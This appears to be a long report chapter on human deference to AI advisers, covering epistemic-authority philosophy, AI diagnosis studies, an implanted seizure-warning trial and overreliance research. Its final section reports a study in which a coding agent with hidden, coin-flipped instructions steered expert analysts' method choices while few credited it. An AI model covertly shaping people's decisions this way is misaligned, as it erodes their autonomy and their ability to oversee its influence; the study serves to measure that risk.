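The person and the machine disagree on 300 questions, or 30%, and the machine is right in 225 of those, or three quarters. Suppose the person insists on their own answer in 100 of the disagreements, with no insight into which ones to choose. The person will be right in about 25 of these, while the machine would have been right in about 75, so the pair's score falls from 900 to about 850. Every such override lowers the expected score, so the best policy is never to override.

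Zagzebski supports the same conclusion with experiments on guessing the colour of a light. If the light flashes green 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

Raz assumes that the person has no other relevant information. Most people have some, because they are surer of some answers than of others. The machine's answer has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the odds rule from the well example implies that the person should override the machine only when they are more than 90% sure of their own answer (odds better than 9 to 1).

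Suppose the person is 95% sure of 200 answers and 70% sure of the other 800. If they are well calibrated, they get 190 and 560 right, still 750 in total. If they follow the machine on everything except the 200 answers they are surest of, the pair gets 190 of those and 720 of the rest right, for a total of 910. This is only 10 more than if they always followed the machine, because the two disagree on only 28 of the 200 questions, and the person is right on 19 of those.

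The gain also depends on the person's confidence being accurate. If only 160 of the 200 "sure" answers are right, the same policy does worse than copying the machine.

| Policy | Well-calibrated person | Overconfident person |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the person | 750 | 750 |
| Always follow the machine | 900 | 900 |
| Override only when the person feels 95% sure | 910 | 880 |

(The overconfident person gets 590 of the other 800 right, which keeps their total at 750.) Both people feel equally sure, so neither can tell which column they are in without a record of how often they have been right when they felt that way. An underconfident person whose best answers are right 95% of the time, but who feels only 80% sure of them, will never override the machine and will miss the ten extra correct answers.

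The 90% threshold changes when the prior odds aren't even. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease. The machine answers "no" for one patient with 90% confidence, while a doctor with independent evidence is 85% sure the answer is "yes". The machine's figure only repeats the proportion of patients who don't have the disease, so it adds no evidence about this one. Multiplying the machine's odds by the doctor's and dividing by the prior odds gives a combined probability of disease of 85%, so the doctor should override the machine despite being less than 90% sure.

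### Weighing the answer instead

Lackey rejects preemption and thinks that people should always weigh an expert's answer as evidence alongside everything else they know. In this view, an expert is an adviser, like an expert witness whose testimony the jury compares with the rest of the case.

Lackey argues against Raz that a person can follow an authority every time without setting their own reasons aside. If they give the authority's answer enough weight to always outweigh their own reasons, they will score the same as if they had set those reasons aside. Lackey also suggests policies that would score higher than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one is certain it is wrong. The table above shows that this works for a well-calibrated person and fails for an overconfident one. Another suggestion is to make an exception only when one *knows* the authority is wrong.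 That could never lower the score, but it is hard to apply because people who are wrongly certain usually think they know.

Lackey's best argument concerns absurd answers. Zagzebski allows that a patient can stop treating a doctor as an authority if the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. But a patient who had set aside what they know about pills would see nothing wrong with the prescription, so noticing the absurdity involves some weighing of the doctor's advice against that knowledge.

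This argument succeeds against the strict form of preemption but leaves room for a weaker one. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a version in which a person may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. In the example with the machine, the two views lead to nearly the same behaviour. They differ only over the 28 of the 300 disagreements in which the person is 95% sure, and on both views the person defers in the other 272.

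### What the machine doesn't know

So far the machine and the person have differed only in accuracy. A person may also know a particular fact that the machine lacks, and Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a precise account of what to do then. Elga distinguishes an adviser's information from its judgement, meaning the way it forms opinions from that information. Someone who defers to both treats the adviser as an "expert":

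$$P(H\mid \text{adviser has }P')=P'(H)$$

Here *H* is a claim, *P* is the person's own probability and *P′* is the adviser's. If a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 60%, a listener who defers to the forecaster does too.

Now suppose the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain 5%. The listener shouldn't adopt that figure, but shouldn't ignore it either. They should adopt the probability that the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding. Elga calls this treating the adviser as a "guru":

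$$P(H\mid \text{adviser has }P')=P'(H\mid X)$$

*X* is the listener's extra information. The listener still defers completely to the forecaster's judgement, but not to the forecaster's information.

The geologist can update the AI's odds in the same way. Suppose the AI gives a 90% probability that the rock is soft, but the geologist knows that a drill broke on the next plot last week. If such a breakage is 20 times as likely when the rock here is hard, the odds of soft rock fall from 9:1 to 9:20, a probability of about 31%. The geologist should then reject the AI's answer while still accepting its reading of the survey. But if the AI's estimate already took the broken drill into account, this update would count the breakage twice.

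A person can often give an AI system an extra fact and ask again, whereas they usually have to guess what a human adviser would conclude from it. A link that carries only an answer and a confidence level would remove this option, which is a good reason to keep a keyboard or voice channel alongside it.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. A forecast that it will rain eggplants should make people doubt the forecaster, and nobody should be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers. But Elga also warns against downgrading an adviser by treating each disagreement as the adviser's mistake. In the example above, someone who did this would conclude that the machine was right only 70% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. It takes an independent check to find out who was wrong in a disagreement.

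### A large gap in accuracy

Deference is easiest to defend when the machine is far more accurate than the person. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. According to the abstract, quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors. On 325 cases from an emergency department, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

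*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil. They can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only the findings they ask for. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as correct.

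MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays five members of a medical panel. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests unlikely to reveal much. The panel adds less to diagnostic accuracy than the underlying model does. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

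If the doctors' errors were independent of the system's, a doctor would be right and the system wrong in about 6% of the journal cases, and the reverse would be true in about 53%. When only one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten. A generalist who disagreed with the system about a similar case, and had no information that the system lacked, should almost always defer to it.

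The result doesn't extend to every doctor. Punto Informatico notes that the study did not include the specialists or whole teams who would handle such cases in practice. The headline comparison is also between doctors and the AI, so it does not measure how well a doctor would do after seeing the AI's answer.

Simulated cases also leave much untested. The gatekeeper answers clearly and in writing, whereas a real patient may be frightened, forget a symptom or describe it badly. Nori and colleagues asked doctors to review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, and the doctors found none that gave away the diagnosis. But when a doctor or AI orders a test that the original patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result instead of reporting a real measurement.

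According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the emergency records came from patients whom the hospital admitted and who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong with them, and a system can do well on the admitted patients while alarming many of the others. Clinicians also checked the reference diagnoses for 71 of the emergency records and corrected 13. If the unchecked records contain errors at a similar rate, nearly a fifth of their reference diagnoses are wrong. The study did not test whether patients would recover faster or live longer. Microsoft plans a trial with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

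Evidence from real hospital records suggests a smaller gap. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel gave an OpenAI model the text of emergency records and compared its diagnoses with those of two experienced doctors, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for the doctors, as Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports. With even prior odds, a doctor would need to be more than 67% sure to override an adviser that accurate. Doctors who have examined the patient may often be that sure, and may have seen or heard something not in the text.

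In a trial at a Boston clinic, Google's medical chatbot AMIE questioned 98 patients before their appointments. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the diagnosis the patient eventually received was among the chatbot's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, but it was the first suggestion in only 56%. The 90% figure is useful to a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to consider, but a doctor who is thinking of adopting AMIE's top answer should use the 56% figure.

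### When a good record doesn't carry over

A machine that is reliable on one kind of question may be unreliable on another that looks similar. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal they can't see. An AI system examines a photograph of the animal and reports how likely it is to be a dog rather than a wolf. The system has an excellent record, but every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, and it has learned to detect the snow. It could therefore mistake a wolf photographed on grass for a dog, and the person could adopt the wolf.

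Human experts have limits too, but patients can reasonably defer to cardiologists about the heart even if cardiologists know little about teeth. Zagzebski's version of deference already applies only within an authority's scope. The AI system's scope is harder to judge because it may follow a boundary that nobody would think of. People know roughly where cardiology ends, but the adopter has no reason to ask whether there was snow in the photograph. Babushkina concludes that people who use AI to make decisions are obliged to evaluate the reasons for believing its output. Most users can't do this by inspecting a neural network, but they can ask what kinds of cases it was tested on.

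### Questions of value

It may never be reasonable to defer on some questions. The usual examples are moral, such as whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that people have no independent check for identifying moral experts. People can compare a forecaster's record with the weather, but they have no agreed list of correct moral answers to compare with a machine's.

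Zagzebski, who defends moral and religious authority, argues that a person may defer if they conscientiously judge that the resulting belief is more likely to survive their own careful reflection than one they worked out themselves. Lackey replies that a member of a white supremacist group could meet this condition, because the group has shaped the beliefs its members use when they reflect. The same problem would arise with an AI system that had spent years influencing what its user thinks.

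There is still a case for some moral deference. Lackey imagines a person who knows they are bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If the person weighs the colleague's opinion against their own, the bias they are trying to correct will affect the weighing. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, argues that moral advice is useful partly because it stops people from reasoning their way back to what suits them. This is a good reason to accept correction where one knows one is biased, but a much weaker reason to accept a machine's verdict on moral questions in general.

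Many practical decisions combine a factual question with a question of value, and a person can defer on the first without deferring on the second. Suppose a machine estimates a 10% chance that a lump is cancerous and recommends waiting. A patient who thinks that missing a cancer would be 20 times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy should want the biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above about 5%. The patient can therefore accept the machine's estimate and still reject its recommendation. A linked system that gives only the recommendation answers both questions for the patient.

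Deference can also leave a person with an answer they can't explain. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2015) makes this loss of understanding central to its criticism of preemption. In an example from Lackey, an oncologist correctly tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but she got the diagnosis from a colleague who had no time to explain it, so she can't answer the patient's questions. Lackey thinks the oncologist knows the diagnosis but isn't yet in a position to assert it as an expert. A doctor who received only a diagnosis from a linked AI system would be in the same position. That may be acceptable when the only question is which treatment to start in the next minute, but not when the patient has to decide whether to have the treatment.

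### Keeping the ability to stop

A person who always defers may lose the skill needed to notice if the machine becomes unreliable. Lackey adds that they also miss evidence, since they have no reason to look for it. If they later reject the authority, they have little basis for their own judgment.

The arithmetic shows why skill matters even for a person who never overrides. If the person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability:

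$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)$$

Suppose a faulty update lowers the machine's accuracy from 90% to 65%. The table shows how often a person would disagree with the machine before and after the update.

| Person's accuracy | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 42.5% |
| 60% | 42% | 47% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |

If the machine became less accurate, a person who had kept their original skill would soon see that they disagreed with it more often. Someone whose accuracy had slipped to 60% would need far more cases to notice, and someone who was only guessing would never notice from the disagreements, however bad the machine became.

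Losing a skill can do harm even when an AI system does the job better, because the system's accuracy can change from one year to the next. Few people regret being slow at long division, but calculators don't have this problem. The loss would matter less if somebody else regularly compared the system's answers with what happened. When outcomes take years to appear, or never do, the person's own judgement may be the only check available.

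That check works only if the person forms a view before seeing the machine's answer. They can then follow the machine anyway, which takes longer but doesn't reduce accuracy. Experiments usually include this step. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had several steps, in which people typically answer, see the AI's advice and answer again. A link that delivers the machine's answer as soon as a question arises would remove the step, so its designers would have to delay the answer. In an emergency there may be no time for the delay, and the person would need to practise on other occasions.

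### What a linked person needs to know

Deference is justified only if someone knows the machine's record on questions of the same kind. The most important cases are those where the person and the machine disagreed, and in the example above, a hundred past questions would include only about 30 of them. If the machine was right in three quarters of those, its true accuracy in disagreements could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. That range is enough to show that the person should usually defer, but it is too wide to set a precise threshold.

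The person also needs to know how confident the machine is in each answer. A system that is right 90% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. With even prior odds, a person who disagrees with it and is 80% sure should defer on the easy questions and override it on the hard ones. If the link delivers only "yes" or "no", the person has to use the 90% average and will defer on both. Users can check whether the machine's stated confidence is calibrated only by comparing it with how often the machine has been right.

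Finally, the link has to be working. Suppose it reverses the machine's answer in 5% of cases. The person then receives the right answer 86% of the time, so the override threshold falls from 90% to 86%. If the link reverses 20% of answers, the person receives the right answer only 74% of the time. The person, who is right 75% of the time, would do slightly better alone, even though the machine's accuracy hasn't changed.

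A linked person need not check all of this personally. Most patients don't know their surgeon's record, and rely on hospitals and regulators to keep incompetent surgeons out of the operating theatre. Regulators could similarly check an AI system's record and calibration, but they can't tell whether a person's link is working at a given moment. The person would easily notice if the link went dead, but not if it occasionally reversed an answer. The device could test for such faults by regularly sending signals whose correct content the person already knows.

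## Deferring to an implanted adviser: the seizure-warning trial

Between 2010 and 2012, 15 people in Australia with severe epilepsy lived with an implant that continuously estimated how likely they were to have a seizure. A handheld display showed the estimate as a coloured light, and they decided how to respond. This is the closest anyone has come so far to living with an AI adviser wired to the brain. The Seattle company NeuroVista made the device and funded the trial, which Cook, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) describe in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*.

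### From the cortex to a coloured light

The device worked as follows:

1. Surgeons laid 16 electrodes on the surface of the cortex, over the area where they believed the patient's seizures began.
2. Wires ran under the skin to a unit in the chest, which sampled each electrode 400 times a second and sent the recording wirelessly to the handheld display.
3. Software in the display split the signals into frequency bands and calculated 16 measurements, such as the average energy in one band over five seconds.
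4. A classifier compared those measurements with examples from the patient's own past, some recorded shortly before seizures and others at quiet times.
5. The display showed red for a high likelihood of a seizure, white for a moderate one and blue for a low one, and it could also beep.

Cook, Varsavsky and colleagues (2014) add in *The Dynamics of the Epileptic Brain Reveal Long-Memory Processes* that the software held a light steady when the estimate hovered around a threshold, so that rapid changes wouldn't confuse the patient.

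Each patient had a personal algorithm. For the first few months, the system recorded without showing warnings. NeuroVista's computers then searched 288 possible measurements for the 16 that best predicted that patient's seizures, according to *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019), an account by the device's developers.

### Results in ten patients

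The red light's sensitivity is the share of seizures that happened while it was on. The advisory phase, when patients saw live warnings, could begin only if this sensitivity was above 65% on the recordings. It also had to be higher than that of a light that came on at random for the same share of the time, because a light that is always red would have a sensitivity of 100%.

One patient had the implant removed before the researchers had enough recordings, and three patients' algorithms failed the test. The other 11 patients entered the advisory phase with algorithms whose estimated sensitivities ranged from 65% to 100%. One of them lost the device after an infection, and the other ten completed four months of live warnings.

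Medthority (2013) reported a sensitivity of 56% to 100% for eight patients at four months. The patient-by-patient results from DiLorenzo and colleagues also include the other two patients who finished, whose sensitivities were 54% and 18%. The average for all ten was 66%, and six fell below the 65% their algorithms had needed to exceed. When algorithms are selected by test score, some pass partly by luck, so some decline afterwards is normal. Brain signals also drift, and many patients needed their algorithm retrained about every four months.

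These five patients show how much the adviser's quality varied:

| Trial patient | Seizures in the live phase | Seizures under red | Time red | Time blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (woman, 49) | 3 | 100% | 3% | 88% |
| 2 (man, 44) | 3 | 100% | 31% | 56% |
| 1 (man, 26) | 7 | 86% | 27% | 7% |
| 3 (woman, 22) | 58 | 56% | 29% | never enabled |
| 9 (woman, 51) | 49 | 18% | 11% | 48% |

One of the two perfect scores is stronger evidence than the other. If seizures came at random times, a light that was red 3% of the time would be red for three in a row about once in 37,000 tries, and one that was red 31% of the time, about once in 33. Even for patient 14, three seizures are too few to establish a sensitivity near 100%, because a light that was red for only half of all seizures would be red for three in a row one time in eight. For patient 9, seizures were slightly less frequent per hour under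 red than under white.

The blue light worked well enough to be switched on for five of the ten patients. Four of them had no seizures under blue, and the fifth, patient 9, had about one in 49 seizures under blue. DiLorenzo and colleagues suggest that a light this reliable might let people walk outside alone or perhaps swim. That seems premature for patient 1, whose light was blue only 7% of the time. A light that turned blue at random that often would have had about a 60% chance of not being blue during any of his seven seizures.

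### What the lights meant for daily decisions

DiLorenzo and colleagues show two stretches, of 14 and 19 days, in which every seizure happened during a red period. The two stretches included five seizures and 14 red periods, so at least nine red periods, or about two a week, passed without a seizure.

A patient can reasonably act on a light that is wrong this often if the precaution is a minor inconvenience. Suppose a seizure follows 36% of red lights (5 in 14), and the patient thinks a seizure in the bath would be 100 times as bad as postponing the bath. Postponing is then worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1%. Missing a day's work is much more disruptive, and a patient who stayed home after every red light might soon lose the job.

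Missed seizures matter most to a patient who relaxes when the light isn't red. Patient 3 had 44% of her seizures while the light was white, so she needed to keep taking her usual precautions all the time. Her light was also red for about seven hours a day, which is far too long to spend lying down.

The length of the warning also varied, from 5 minutes to 16 hours with an average of 114 minutes, and the light didn't show how long the person had. In the 19-day stretch, the three warnings came about 15, 6 and 30 minutes before the seizures. Six minutes is long enough to get out of a bath, but probably too short for a swallowed pill to take effect.

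### Six patients' accounts

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the patients, five in person and one by email. Four said the device gave them more confidence or control, and one of them felt able to do things like play cricket. Another patient ignored the lights and "just kept on doing my own thing".

One woman found the device distressing. She had had seizures since she was 16 but had never thought of herself as an epileptic. The display was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel she had "no control", and she became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

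Rita Leggett, trial patient 14, was the most enthusiastic of the six and said that the device "became me". Christine Kenneally later interviewed her for *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* in The New Yorker. Leggett was at the hairdresser when she got her first red light, and she went home to bed. Later, she took medication whenever the light turned red.

Kenneally also met Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22 and hated the device almost at once. It warned her of up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. Galvin is probably patient 3 in the table, judging by her age and the number of unnoticed seizures, and her story closely resembles that of the woman who felt she had no control.

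Gilbert and colleagues attribute that woman's distress to her self-image, since the warnings kept reminding her of an illness she had tried to ignore. They suggest that researchers might be justified in excluding people with similar difficulties from trials until the risk is better understood. But if she was patient 3, she also had a much worse adviser than Leggett. Leggett's light was blue for about 21 hours a day and red for about 43 minutes, whereas patient 3's was red for seven hours and never blue. Many people would find that oppressive whatever they thought of their epilepsy. Limiting how long the light may be red each day could protect such patients without excluding them.

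Six interviews can show that both reactions occur, but not how common either is. The six patients were volunteers, and Gilbert first contacted Leggett two years after she lost the device. Mark Cook and Terence O'Brien, who co-wrote the interview study, had also helped to run the trial. Interviews cannot establish whether a patient's confidence was justified. Leggett said that "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possibly distorted view of her abilities.

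Patients' questionnaire scores for anxiety, depression, seizure severity and quality of life did not change significantly after four months of warnings. The trial had so few patients that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Average scores could also hide large effects in opposite directions, such as Leggett's gain and Galvin's loss.

### Advice the patient cannot check

In most of the earlier cases, the person had some evidence of their own. A geologist can inspect the springs, and a doctor can examine the patient. But a person who feels well has very little evidence about whether a seizure is an hour away, even though it would happen in their own brain. Some people with epilepsy can sense certain seizures coming, often through a sensation called an aura. For others, feeling fine is a poor reason to override a red light.

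Patients often couldn't check the warning afterwards either. Before the trial, Patient 3 had reported about seven seizures a month, but the implant recorded about 127. Another patient reported five a month, but the recordings showed roughly one every three months. A correct warning can therefore look like a false alarm to a patient who doesn't notice the seizure. The researchers worked out what had happened from the brain recordings, patients' diaries and audio that the display recorded automatically, which a patient at home with only the light and their memory could not have done.

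The patient may still know something useful, such as having missed a dose of medication, although the brain signals may already reflect that.

Acting on a warning can also hide whether it was right. Lying down doesn't prevent a seizure, so a patient who lies down can still find out whether one comes. But medication might prevent one, so a patient who takes a pill and has no seizure can't tell whether the pill worked or the warning was false.

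This affects the statistics as well as the patient's impressions. Suppose 20 seizures are coming and the light turns red before 15 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. If medication stops 10 of those 15, only 10 seizures are left to count, five with a red light and five without. The measured sensitivity falls to 50%, and the warnings before the 10 prevented seizures look like false alarms, although the light predicts seizures as well as before.

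Cook told MDedge that some patients in the trial took medication when their light changed, and that the researchers were studying whether it reduced their seizures. The medication could explain part of the fall in sensitivity after the entry test. According to The New Yorker, Leggett's medication prevented her seizures, but the trial recorded three during her live phase, all while her light was red, so it can't have prevented every one.

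The entry test didn't have this problem, because patients had not yet seen any lights. Later checks could use the same method by hiding the lights for a few weeks while the device kept recording, but that would withhold warnings from people who had come to depend on them.

### Whether warnings enlarge a life or direct it

The case for the device is that uncertainty restricts people more than the seizures do. DiLorenzo and colleagues note that many patients spend less than 1% of their time having seizures but can't plan the rest because they never know when the next one will come. A warning lets them choose when to bathe, cook or go out. Leggett used the warnings this way, and said she could make decisions without worrying about what might happen.

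In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Operational autonomy is choosing how to reach a goal, as a driver-assistance system does. Strategic autonomy is choosing among goals within a wider plan, as a self-driving car does when it picks a detour. Moral autonomy is recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting, which Richter thinks no machine can do. Richter thinks people may hand over the first two to a BCI if this does not reduce their own autonomy.

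NeuroVista's device seems to pass this test easily, since it left all the choices to the patient and gave them more knowledge to plan with. But Richter takes seriously Kellmeyer and colleagues' objection that a warning pressures the patient to do whatever is safest. If a patient has a seizure on a staircase after a red light, it can look like their own fault rather than bad luck. A patient might then stay at home to avoid blame, even when the outing was worth the risk.

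The device can have either effect, depending partly on how informative the light is. Leggett's long blue periods let her do things she would otherwise have avoided. A patient whose light is often red and never blue gets new restrictions without that benefit. The effect also depends on whether the patient is free to disregard the device. Leggett turned off the beep because it was too loud, and another patient ignored the lights altogether. Patients would have less of that freedom if an employer required staff to go home whenever the light turned red.

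Richter would go further and let a device act by itself when there is no time for the patient to decide, provided that the patient can override it when there is time. The patient would no longer have the burden of responding to each warning, but would also lose the chance to decide that a particular warning isn't worth acting on.

### When the device has to come out

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million. Nobody would be able to replace a flat battery or repair a broken wire, so the remaining implants had to come out. Galvin was relieved to lose hers, but Leggett wept in 2020, more than six years later, when she talked about losing hers. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which followed one participant over six years, reports lasting trauma after the removal.

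Zhao and Lin argue for renewed consent using the case of "Patient R", whose account matches Leggett's. They also want patients to be able to leave a study without giving up the device. If the device has become part of how the person acts, the default should be to keep it unless it poses a serious health risk that doctors can't manage. One objection is that the patient agreed to removal in advance. Zhao and Lin reply that doctors don't normally hold a competent patient to an advance directive once the patient has changed their mind.

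This would probably not have saved Leggett's implant, because Zhao and Lin's procedure also requires a realistic plan for maintaining it, and there was none after NeuroVista closed. For her to keep the device, someone would have had to set aside money for its upkeep before the operation. Zhao and Lin's proposals would have given her psychological support, and she had no counselling after the trial.

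*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, objects that talk of "forced explantation" overlooks doctors' duty to avoid unnecessary harm. This objection is a good defence of removing an infected implant, but a weaker defence of removal when the harm comes from a company's failure to plan for its own closure.

As of 2026, the established epilepsy implants treat seizures rather than advise the patient. CURE Epilepsy's *Theraputic Devices on the Horizon* (2026) lists three kinds that US regulators have approved: vagus nerve stimulators in 1997, NeuroPace's responsive stimulator in 2013 and deep brain stimulators in 2018.

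The nearest successor to NeuroVista's device is Epiminder's Minder, which records brain activity continuously from under the scalp. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised it for monitoring patients remotely. Dallas Innovates' *With U.S. HQ in Dallas, Epiminder Gets FDA Authorization for Implantable Monitor* quotes the company's plan to add "advance notice of seizures through AI-enabled forecasting". Epiminder's *A Prospective Study to Evaluate the Use of the Minder Device*, a 210-person trial that began in December 2025, compares Minder with standard care for collecting reliable seizure data, so it won't test how patients respond to live warnings.

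## Why people follow wrong advice, and what reduces it

Patients in the seizure trial had little evidence of their own for judging whether a red light was right. But people also follow bad advice on questions they could have answered correctly alone. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people saw AI advice on a screen. Two studies by one British group also recorded people's brain signals as they responded to AI cues that were sometimes wrong.

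### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct |

Each has its own rate:

$$o=\frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{all wrong advice}},\qquad u=\frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}$$

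Experiments often report only the share of advice that people followed, which measures neither. Suppose four people each get the same 100 pieces of yes-or-no advice, of which 80 are right:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Share followed | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
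| Cara | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 100% | 25% | 60% |
| Dev | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Ann, Ben and Cara each follow 80% of the advice, but Ann never makes a mistake, Ben chooses at random which advice to follow, and Cara rejects only good advice. Dev follows all the wrong advice, which is the worst possible overreliance rate, but still does better than Ben, who doesn't know when to overrule the machine.

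If a share *q* of the advice is right, final accuracy on yes-or-no questions is:

$$\text{accuracy}=q(1-u)+(1-q)(1-o)$$

When 90% of the advice is right, a remedy makes the person more accurate only if it lowers overreliance by more than nine percentage points for each point it adds to underreliance. A warning that makes people suspicious of all advice will usually make them less accurate.

Rates of overreliance are also hard to measure, because someone who would have made the same mistake without the advice still counts as overreliant. To account for this, researchers need either the person's answer from before the advice or a comparison group that got no advice.

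### When an answer is always available

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking and checking for oneself. It can make people act on a false alarm or miss a problem because no alarm went off.

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In their experiments with 1,372 people, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with a correct AI than with no AI, and 15 points lower with a wrong one. Confidence rose in both cases. If those effects stayed the same in other settings, an AI that was right more than 37.5% of the time would raise average accuracy. That threshold is very low, which helps explain why the habit persists. People who surrender to a fairly good system are usually better off, and their increased confidence doesn't help them notice when they aren't.

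Advice can also make people answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know", but they did so far less often when given the AI's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled.

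Wrong advice is a serious problem for a linked pair that pools answers by confidence. If the person sees the AI's wrong answer first and becomes more confident because of it, the pooling rule counts the AI's mistake once as the AI's vote and again, with extra weight, as the person's.

Marcoccia and colleagues' figures show how little people resist bad answers. They don't predict how much harm an ordinary chatbot does, because real advisers are rarely wrong every time. They also can't measure underreliance, because the AI was always wrong and people had no right advice to reject.

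### Advice set by a coin flip

The people in those experiments were answering questions they found hard, so professionals working in their own field might resist wrong advice better. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

The paper behind that summary, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested the assumption on 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the study of what causes what. Each worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to estimate whether an advice programme for farmers in a fictional cooperative had raised productivity, and to recommend expanding or ending the programme.

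The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to back down if the data clearly favoured the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

They chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each one:

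| Decision | Followed the agent |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| Which method of comparison to use | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate should cover | 81% |

The analysts would match the agent half the time by chance. They would match it 86% of the time if the coin determined 72% of the decisions and they made the other 28% themselves, matching the agent by chance in half of those.

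Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports on analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Having an opinion beforehand therefore gave only limited protection.

This isn't overreliance in the strict sense, because neither option was wrong, and it isn't clearly deference either. TecnoAndroid objects that people can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their autonomy, and the same applies to the geologist who reads the AI's analysis and finds it persuasive. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that their analysts may have been persuaded or may have merely gone along. But if the coin had landed the other way, the same analysts would have heard an equally honest case for the opposite choice, and most would apparently have accepted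 it. They were judging whether one argument was good, which is easier than judging which of two is better.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts justified their choices with the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who thought it had taken the lead.

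The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it first appears, because the analysts were explaining why their choices were sound, and a doctor who justifies a prescription doesn't usually mention the textbook. But older research on experts suggests that they lack awareness of what influences them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as they swayed students', but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it.

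The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069), even with a more lenient one-sided test. By that stage the analysts had a numerical result to compare with a fixed threshold, so there was less room for persuasion.

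However, the earlier choices had helped produce that number. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned leanings on the methods correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. As in the well example, whoever settles the premises can largely determine the conclusion.

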